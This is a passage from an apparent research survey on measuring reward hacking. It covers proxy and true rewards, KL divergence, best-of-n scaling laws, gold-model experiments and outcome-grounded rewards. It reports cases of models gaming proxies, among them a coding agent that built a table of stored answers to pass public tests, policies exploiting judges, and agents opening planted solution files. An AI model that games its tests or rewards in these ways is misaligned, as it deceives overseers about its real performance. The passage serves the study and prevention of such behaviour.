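The cause is also uncertain. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions asked for the answer on the last line. The model may have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, or it may have written until the limit cut off its answer. Both are failures of the proxy, but only the first would mean that the model had become less likely to commit to an answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help distinguish these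 explanations. The experiment was also only a single training run.

The study tracked the relation between the two rewards with a rolling correlation, which measures whether outputs with a higher proxy reward also had a higher true reward over a window of 128 recent values. A correlation near 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together, and one near 0 means they have little or no linear relation. The final correlation was −0.020. Correlation ignores average levels, so it can stay high within each window while average true utility falls from one window to the next.

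In this study the correlation stayed near zero throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under the starting policy, to exclude rewards that never tracked the goal. By that standard, the legal experiment is weak evidence that optimisation made a good measure fail, and mostly shows what happens when a model maximises a score that was never informative.

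The second measure, the regret gap, compares gains since the start of training:

regret gap = proxy gain − α · true gain.

The constant α converts true reward into proxy units. It is the covariance of the two smoothed rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, calculated over the first 10% of training. Suppose the proxy rises by 2 for each unit of true reward during that period, so α is 2. If the proxy has gained 3 later in training and the true reward has gained 0.5, the regret gap is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. In the legal study, the gap reached values near 2 and ended at 1.097. According to the paper, this means about 1.1 units of proxy reward came without a matching true gain.

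This reading assumes that the two rewards move together during the first 10% of training, and here they apparently did not. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If α came out negative for this reason, a later fall in true reward would make the regret gap smaller even though the outcome was worse. The figure of 1.097 is therefore hard to interpret or compare with results from other experiments.

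### Rules for keeping the measure honest

Experimenters should not use true utility to tune the training, decide when to stop or choose a checkpoint. Each of these choices would optimise partly for true utility and make the proxy look safer than it would be for a developer who cannot see true utility. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and their main table gives the result for the strength that produced the highest true reward. This shows the best the penalty can achieve, though they also plot the results for the other strengths.

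The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of method. *Rubric Dropout* tests a method that ignores a random part of the scoring rubric at each training step. In the science experiment with the largest model, the best checkpoint scored 69.8 with half the rubric dropped and 67.5 without the method. The average scores over a fixed window late in training were 57.4 with the method and 50.4 without it. Comparing only the best checkpoints would have hidden most of this difference, because the method mainly slowed the decline after the peak.

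If the experiment needs a stopping rule, it should use a signal that does not involve true utility. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes one based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become when the policy sees only the question. In four training runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest score. The training reward did not indicate this point, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly so.

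The proxy and true utility also need a common scale before one can be subtracted from the other. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), both rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a shared range is not enough, because a change of 0.1 could be large for one reward and trivial for the other. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract each reward's mean under the starting policy and divide by its standard deviation under that policy. Every arm of the experiment should use the same starting mean and standard deviation for true utility. The experimenter should still report plain quantities such as accuracy, which revealed the collapse in the legal study.

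Measurement error needs its own check. Biddulph and Carroll had two people each assign 120 labels using the same rules as their language-model judges. The judges agreed with the people on 88% of labels, and the people agreed with each other on 93%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that combining several people's labels into one can make a judge seem as good as a person when the people themselves disagree. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for clear and disputed cases.

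Sometimes the experimenter knows the direction of a measurement's error but not its size. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants forbidden files, such as a hidden solution, and records whether an agent opens them. Every recorded hack is real, but agents may also cheat in ways that aren't recorded, so the measured rate is a lower bound. If hacks are easier to record in one arm of an experiment than in the other, the arm with the higher measured rate may not be the one that hacked more.

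Finally, people should check outputs from policies that have moved far from their starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did this by optimising several policies against a reward model to different degrees and asking people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavy optimisation, however, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences, which checks on the starting policy alone would not have revealed.

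### When the true utility is itself a model

The main weakness of a learned true utility is that it may misjudge the outputs that strong optimisation produces. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct at first and 50% are correct after heavy optimisation. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones would score the policy at 58% and then 50%, showing a fall of 8 points instead of 10. But if the policy also learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose to 35%, the second score would be 62.5% and the fall would look like an improvement.

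The opposite error is also possible. If the share of correct answers stayed at 60% but the answers took an unfamiliar form, and the judge rejected 30% of the correct ones, measured accuracy would fall from 58% to 46% even though true accuracy had not changed. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its comparison of two judges cannot rule out errors that change with the policy.

There is evidence that learned measures fail in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues had no ceiling arm in their chat experiment because they found that a policy could hack even the large reward model that served as the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without it preferred the original model. An experiment that relied on the judges with the rubric would have reported a success.

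A measure of true utility is especially risky if it is related to the proxy. *Helping or Herding* (2023) used an evaluator trained on the same kind of data as its reward models and cautions that this evaluator "may overstate their performance". Averaging several related judges may not help either. Gleave and Irving (2022) got negative results from combining reward models and suspected the reason was that all of them came from the same pretrained model.

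However, judges don't always get worse. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared language-model judges with people on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Most judges agreed with people more often on the later answers, and none accepted an answer that the people had rejected. The questions were factual and the judges were given the correct answers, so a wrong answer had little chance of persuading them.

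In a comparison of two kinds of reward, the judge's errors may affect one arm more than the other. A language model that reads bookshelf instructions may share the human raters' weakness for a confident tone. If it served as the true utility, it would miss some of the damage in the rating arm and make grounding look less useful than it is. A private set of load tests would favour the outcome arm, because it would miss the same sharp edges as the visible load test. The engineer should inspect a sample of finished shelves from the most heavily optimised policy in each arm. If the inspections and the cheap measure rank the arms differently, the experimenter should go by the inspections.

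## Measuring and raising optimisation pressure

In the invented results for the four arms, the columns were labelled from no optimisation to heavy optimisation. A real experiment has to replace those labels with numbers that mean the same thing in every arm. Otherwise, a reward may seem to resist Goodhart's law only because the optimiser applied less pressure to it. Several scales are available, but each can make comparisons between grounded and ungrounded rewards misleading.

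### KL divergence and best-of-n

The usual scale is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over every possible output y.

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, taken over the outputs of the new policy. Suppose a policy starts by giving two answers equally often and ends by giving one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so experimenters sample from the trained model and average the logarithms over the sample.

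OpenAI's post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law describes a special case that helps explain the unit. If a policy draws outputs until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's starting probability. One nat therefore means keeping about 37% of the usual outputs, and 10 nats means keeping about one in 22,000.

Best-of-n selection has a simple formula:

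KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula above can be derived from an output's position u in the starting policy's reward ranking, which runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs gives the formula, which comes to 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

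The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely outputs with rewards of 0 and 1, so the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however many draws the selection uses.

This matters for outcome rewards because many of them are pass or fail. Suppose half of the bookshelf instructions pass the load test. Once the search finds one that passes, further draws add nothing, so the policy moves by at most 0.69 nats. A finely graded rating can still distinguish among 1,000 sets of instructions, so picking the highest-rated one can move the policy by up to 5.9 nats. At equal n, the load test could look robust only because further draws had stopped changing the policy. The experimenter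 could have several people build from each set of instructions and use the share of shelves that hold as a finer score, or compare the arms at equal KL.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n spend KL differently

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* optimised the same kind of proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed more KL, both to improve true reward and to damage it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only chooses among that policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the previous step's policy, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of these changes can increase KL without affecting the proxy or true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The paper therefore advises against using KL to compare different optimisers.

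The mismatch seems to arise because real training algorithms don't reach the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL limit. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-n comes close to that solution.

KL is more reliable within a single algorithm, though *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that the KL a training run uses also varies with model size.

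### Training steps and sparse rewards

The same number of training steps can move two policies by very different amounts. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compared two runs of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their loss curves almost coincided, but one run's KL was 3.3 to 3.9 times the other's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that a stronger KL penalty can mean more steps are needed to reach the same distance.

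Sparse rewards cause a larger problem. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this for a pass-or-fail reward as

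pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the model's chance of passing and G is the number of answers. With eight answers, the probability is under 1% if the model passes half the time, 43% if it passes 90% of the time and 92% if it passes 99% of the time.

These wasted groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found identical rewards in 59% of 16,882 training steps in a standard run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late, so late steps applied less pressure on average than early ones. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for exactly matching the correct answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps, while a graded reward for partial overlap provided a signal by step 5.

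In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show how this could distort a comparison of rewards. They trained a small language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and used an exact calculation to score how well each explanation cited the real reasons. One training reward checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. After training, the true score on unseen programs was 0.714, down from 0.731, a difference within the margin of error. Another flawed reward did not penalise irrelevant reasons, and in two runs it lowered the true score to 0.667 and 0.639.

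The decision-only reward therefore looks more robust at equal steps, but it had supplied only 13 effective updates (steps with differences in reward to learn from), while the other flawed reward had supplied 82 and 99. Effective updates are a better measure of pressure than steps, though still a rough one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, one decision-only run fell as far short of its control as the run with the other flawed reward, even though most of that decision-only run's updates also had no difference in reward to learn from.

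### Proxy reward and model size

The proxy reward itself could also serve as the scale, since that is what the optimiser raises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL. This works when both methods optimise the same proxy, but different experimental arms have different proxies. Even on a standardised scale, a pass-or-fail reward soon reaches its maximum. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the decision-only reward reached 1.0 almost at once, so it could not reflect any later change in the policy.

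Model size might seem to be a form of pressure too, because a more capable model can find more exploits. The evidence is mixed:

- Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.
- Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at comparable rates in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.
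- Hacking on coding tasks increased between 7 and 14 billion parameters, from 0.48 to 0.65, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026).
- Larger models hacked less in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though some hacking remained at 32 billion parameters.

A larger model is also better at the real task, which may explain some of the disagreement. It seems safer to repeat the whole comparison at another model size than to use size as a measure of optimisation pressure.

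### Step budgets for coding agents

For an agent that repeatedly revises its own work, the number of revisions is the natural measure of optimisation pressure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a written specification and public tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Private tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the public pass rate minus the private pass rate.

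In one run on a C compiler, extra search led the agent to game the public tests. At an early step, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the public tests and 43% of the private ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the public test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the public tests and none of the private ones, and the search procedure, which used only the public score, kept it.

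Across the benchmark, the typical gap never closed with more search, and for some agents it widened. A positive gap is not always a Goodhart effect, because combining features can be harder than implementing them separately. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the public set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

The paper's appendix reprints an earlier study that measured the effect of step budgets on agents trying to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The public score was the program's speed when run alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. An attempt counted as a hack if it improved the public score but not the private one. The share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

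Some of this rise may come from agents finding their first public speed-up, because a task with no public improvement at step 10 could not count as a hack. The rise therefore doesn't show that true performance fell. Its size is also uncertain, because the study reports an overall hacking rate of 73.8% for these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 57.8% at the end of the runs. Still, more search often improved the public score, which was a measured outcome, without improving the outcome that mattered.

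Step counts are also hard to compare across tasks. A hundred revisions is a lot for a parser but few for an operating system, and one revision can be anything from a changed line to a complete rewrite.

### One flawed proxy, three optimisers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small numerical example in which the choice of optimiser changes the result. The example uses two flawed proxies and a policy with five possible outputs.

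| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one. Before optimisation, the expected true reward is 0.31.

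Wahi applies three optimisers to each proxy. Flexible optimisation, a stand-in for reinforcement learning, can shift probability freely among the five outputs. It multiplies each starting probability by exp(λ × proxy reward), rescales them to add up to 1, and increases λ up to 20. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 draws. Bounded prompting, a stand-in for editing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction, towards a or e, and only up to a limit.

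| Optimiser | Final true reward, proxy A | Final KL, proxy A | True reward at 1.2 nats, proxy A | Final true reward, proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible | 0.40 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 5.3 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Bounded prompting | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, bounded prompting ends with the highest true reward because it moves the policy by only 1.2 nats, so this result does not show that it is the safest method. At that distance, best-of-n and flexible optimisation both achieve higher true reward, which falls later because they move the policy further. These two methods also perform similarly at equal KL, with true rewards of 0.41 and 0.40 at 2.7 nats. This fits the theoretical result that best-of-n approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL limit.

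Proxy B changes the ranking. Its error is in an output that the policy already produces half the time, so even bounded prompting can exploit it, and bounded prompting ends with a lower true reward than flexible optimisation. The example shows that the damage depends on the combination of proxy and optimiser, but we can't use it to estimate how risky real prompt editing is, because the bounded family is invented.

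An experimenter who trained the bookshelf model on load tests but used best-of-n to select by ratings could therefore mistake a difference between optimisers for an effect of grounding. The four-arm design avoids this by using the same optimiser throughout. A crossed design, which uses every reward with every optimiser, requires more runs but is more informative because the experimenter can estimate the effect of grounding separately for each optimiser. This would show, for example, whether grounding has an advantage only under best-of-n.

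### A sweep on robot control

Researchers can raise optimisation pressure in the same way in systems that produce something other than text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulated workspace, the model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a verifier chose the one with the best predicted safety and progress. The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors. In one condition, its object positions were wrong by around 10 centimetres. In two others, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly.

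Over all 60 cases, searching more candidates still helped when the verifier was flawed, but less than when it was perfect. With a flawed verifier, the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, averaged over the three kinds of error. With a perfect verifier, it rose to 49.8%.

Performance did decline in some groups of tasks. In one obstacle-avoidance group with position errors, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.182 to 0.202, while the number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. But Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and with 60 cases and three kinds of error, a few such declines could occur by chance. A new experiment would have to name the groups in advance.

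The number of candidates also understates the optimisation pressure here, because an episode can include 40 separate choices, whereas picking the best of 75 written answers happens only once. Each choice among 75 candidates adds at most 3.3 nats, so an episode can total up to 133 nats.

### Choosing a range and plotting the results

No single scale is reliable, so the experimenter should plot true utility in each arm against KL, effective updates or samples drawn, and standardised proxy reward. If the load-test arm does better than the improved-rating arm at equal steps, but their curves coincide at equal KL, the load test has only moved the policy more slowly. That might help a developer who always trains for a fixed number of steps, but longer training would remove the advantage. A lead on every scale would be much better evidence that grounding helps.

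The range of optimisation pressure has to be wide enough for a decline in true utility to appear. In best-of-n, KL grows with the logarithm of n, so it makes sense to multiply n at each level, for example from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. How large n needs to be depends on how rare the exploits are. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* first used up to 1,000 draws, then extended the range to 60,000 to test its predictions. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 nats before true utility began to fall.

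A large best-of-n sweep is cheaper than it sounds, because one pool of samples serves for every smaller n. Rank the N outputs in the pool from worst to best by proxy reward. The output at rank i is the best of a random subset of size n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four and n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The average true utility, weighted by these probabilities, estimates the result of best-of-2. When n is large, only the outputs near the top have much weight, so the engineer could inspect shelves built from those alone.

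More accurate rewards may need to be tested over a wider range of optimisation pressure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Farias, 2026) models true reward as depending jointly on KL and on the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, so a level of optimisation that lowers true reward with a poorly trained reward model may not do so with a better one. The ordinary-rating arm is a useful check because it is the most likely to fail. If its true utility has not fallen at two successive levels, the optimisation was probably too weak to test any arm's resistance to Goodhart effects. If true utility has fallen in every arm except the outcome arm by the highest level the budget allows, the experimenter should report that level, because a decline could still begin beyond it.

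## Experiments with a gold and a proxy reward model

Much of what researchers know about how true utility rises and then falls comes from one kind of experiment, which uses a large reward model in place of human raters. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI developed it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiment doesn't compare grounded with ungrounded rewards, but it would with different labels, and that comparison could use the paper's fitted curves.

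### The original experiment

Measuring the curves takes far more preference labels than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

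They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it also seems to judge riddles poorly. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

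### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R followed a different curve for each optimiser:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

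The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β · exp(α/β − 1).

In best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, and falls back to its starting level at d = 5. The peak's position is much more sensitive to α/β in reinforcement learning. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3. A small error in estimating α/β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one, so experimenters should report the observed peak whenever the data extend that far.

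In best-of-n, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start. In reinforcement learning, it is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. In both, β determines how quickly the gains shrink as d increases. The proxy's score rises roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to the regressional Goodhart effect, because selecting for noise raises the proxy score more than the gold reward. They attribute β mostly to the extremal Goodhart effect, because the policy moves towards outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

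This is an interpretation, because the experiments did not measure each effect separately. The paper says that a causal effect would look much like a regressional one in these curves, and that its models were probably too weak to produce adversarial effects. None of the formulas tried fitted the proxy scores well, so the difference in slopes is only approximate.

Fitting a formula also assumes that the true reward curve has a shape the formula can produce. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes that true reward can take under best-of-n: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The best-of-n formula can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β. The paper also states a theorem that no other shape is possible for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too strong, because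 true reward can also rise, fall and rise again. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs that the proxy ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for everything else. The average true reward is then 0.09 with one draw, 0.70 with 20, 0.10 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 50,000. An experimenter should plot the measured points beside the fitted curve and be wary of extending the curve past those points.

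### What changes the curves

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew, so the gold reward peaked further from the initial policy. In best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size.

More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

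Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through a larger model or more training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate proxies can produce quite different policies, so a matched comparison may need to control for more than validation loss.

Policy size had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) also found that larger policies gained less. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

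Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty made training settle closer to the starting point but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the experiment with openly available models and randomly mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty of 0.2 removed overoptimisation but noticeably reduced performance. Training five proxies and using their lowest score removed it with a penalty of only 0.01 and no notable loss of performance. Neither method required outcome data, so an experiment testing whether grounding is worthwhile should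 include an ensemble like this as a comparison.

### How the amount of data limits the gain

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias worked out how the peak depends on data. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the policy may have from its starting point. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

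The law comes from a simple selection model with a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant, and the policy has to choose one of them. Its only information about their quality is M comparisons that someone made without knowing the prompt.

A KL budget of K nats limits the gain to σ√(2K). Such a budget allows roughly a choice among e^K answers, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above average when N is large.

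The amount of data also sets a limit, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than choosing the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair within a small set of answers can come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when both budgets are large.

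These limits rise very slowly with data. If pM grows from 1,000 to a million, the data limit rises only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The model also implies that K should grow with log M, because a larger KL budget helps little without the data to guide the choice.

However, the model predicts that true reward levels off, rather than falls, when K gets too large. Its ideal proxy gives an average score to any answer that nobody has compared, so it never systematically overrates unfamiliar answers. Real reward models do overrate them, and the β in Gao and colleagues' curves captures this effect. The law therefore describes how high true reward can peak, but doesn't predict how far it falls afterward.

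To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

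For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit against √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for M and 80.3% for √M. A fit against log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √log M was not statistically significant. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root in √log M.

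Two features of the design limit how well it tests the law. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 comparisons was trained on only two prompts, and M reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also chose the number of draws that gave each proxy its highest gold score. This tests the log M part of the law but not how M and K jointly determine the gain. It also assumes that a developer can observe true utility and stop at the number of draws that maximizes it.

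### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Proxies can also rank differently by the height of the peak than by the result at the end of training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as proxy judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. Some proxy judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

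With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge agreed with gold labels 60% of the time before it was trained on any, and 83% of the time afterwards. The policy trained with the later version of the judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with the earlier version was at 542. The more accurate judge therefore produced the higher peak but the lower final rating, so which judge looks better depends on which of these is compared.

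The choice of gold judge may partly explain why the judges that answered immediately did better. The gold judge also answered immediately, and Raychev and colleagues trained it by the same method as those judges, so they may share its errors. A limited follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### Why gold labels cannot test grounding

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels are correct by definition because the gold model both supplies them and defines the truth. All the overoptimisation therefore comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that in real training, errors also arise because people sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Outcome rewards are supposed to prevent errors like this, but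 the gold-model design leaves them out.

Older work shows that outcome labels don't remove the peak by themselves. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to predict whether a solution to a school-level maths problem had the right final answer, then used it to choose among new solutions. With a verifier of 6 billion parameters, performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, or 5 nats, and then began to fall. They also measured performance by final answers, so the labels and the true utility were the same, and the decline must have come from wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The experiment had no arm with labels based on opinion, so it can't show whether outcome labels delayed the peak.

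The closest existing comparison is in robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images against an instruction. Another came from a small classifier that also used only camera images, but was trained on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. A control arm used the simulator's measurement of how far the drawer had opened. The table gives the changes from the same starting policy, in percentage points.

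| Reward | Change in success | Change in opening the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier trained on outcomes | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The classifier did about as well as the true measurement and far better than Robometer. But it was built for this one task, and its training data included attempts by policies that Luo and colleagues had already optimised against learned rewards, so the data probably included the mistakes that Robometer rewards. The classifier was also far better at the key distinction between a success and a wrong-drawer attempt, scoring the success higher 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer. The result fits the claim about grounding, but the classifier's greater accuracy could fully explain it.

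Luo and colleagues used the classifier to test the explanation that, under light optimisation, a type of failure becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outputs it can replace. Robometer's average reward was 0.70 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.34 for all attempts, while the classifier's averages were 0.05 and 0.12. An experimenter can calculate these averages from the starting policy's outputs before any training, so the explanation would be useful in any comparison of rewards. Luo and colleagues predicted the result correctly in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

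### Adding labels from consequences

A fair version of the experiment would change only the source of the labels in Gao and colleagues' design. In the bookshelf task, the experimenter would draw, say, 20,000 pairs of instructions from the starting policy and collect two labels for each pair. For the appearance label, a rater reads both sets of instructions and chooses the better one. For the consequence label, someone builds both shelves and chooses the one that holds more weight. Since this requires 40,000 shelves, a simulated workshop would be more practical, as long as the simulator also defines the true utility.

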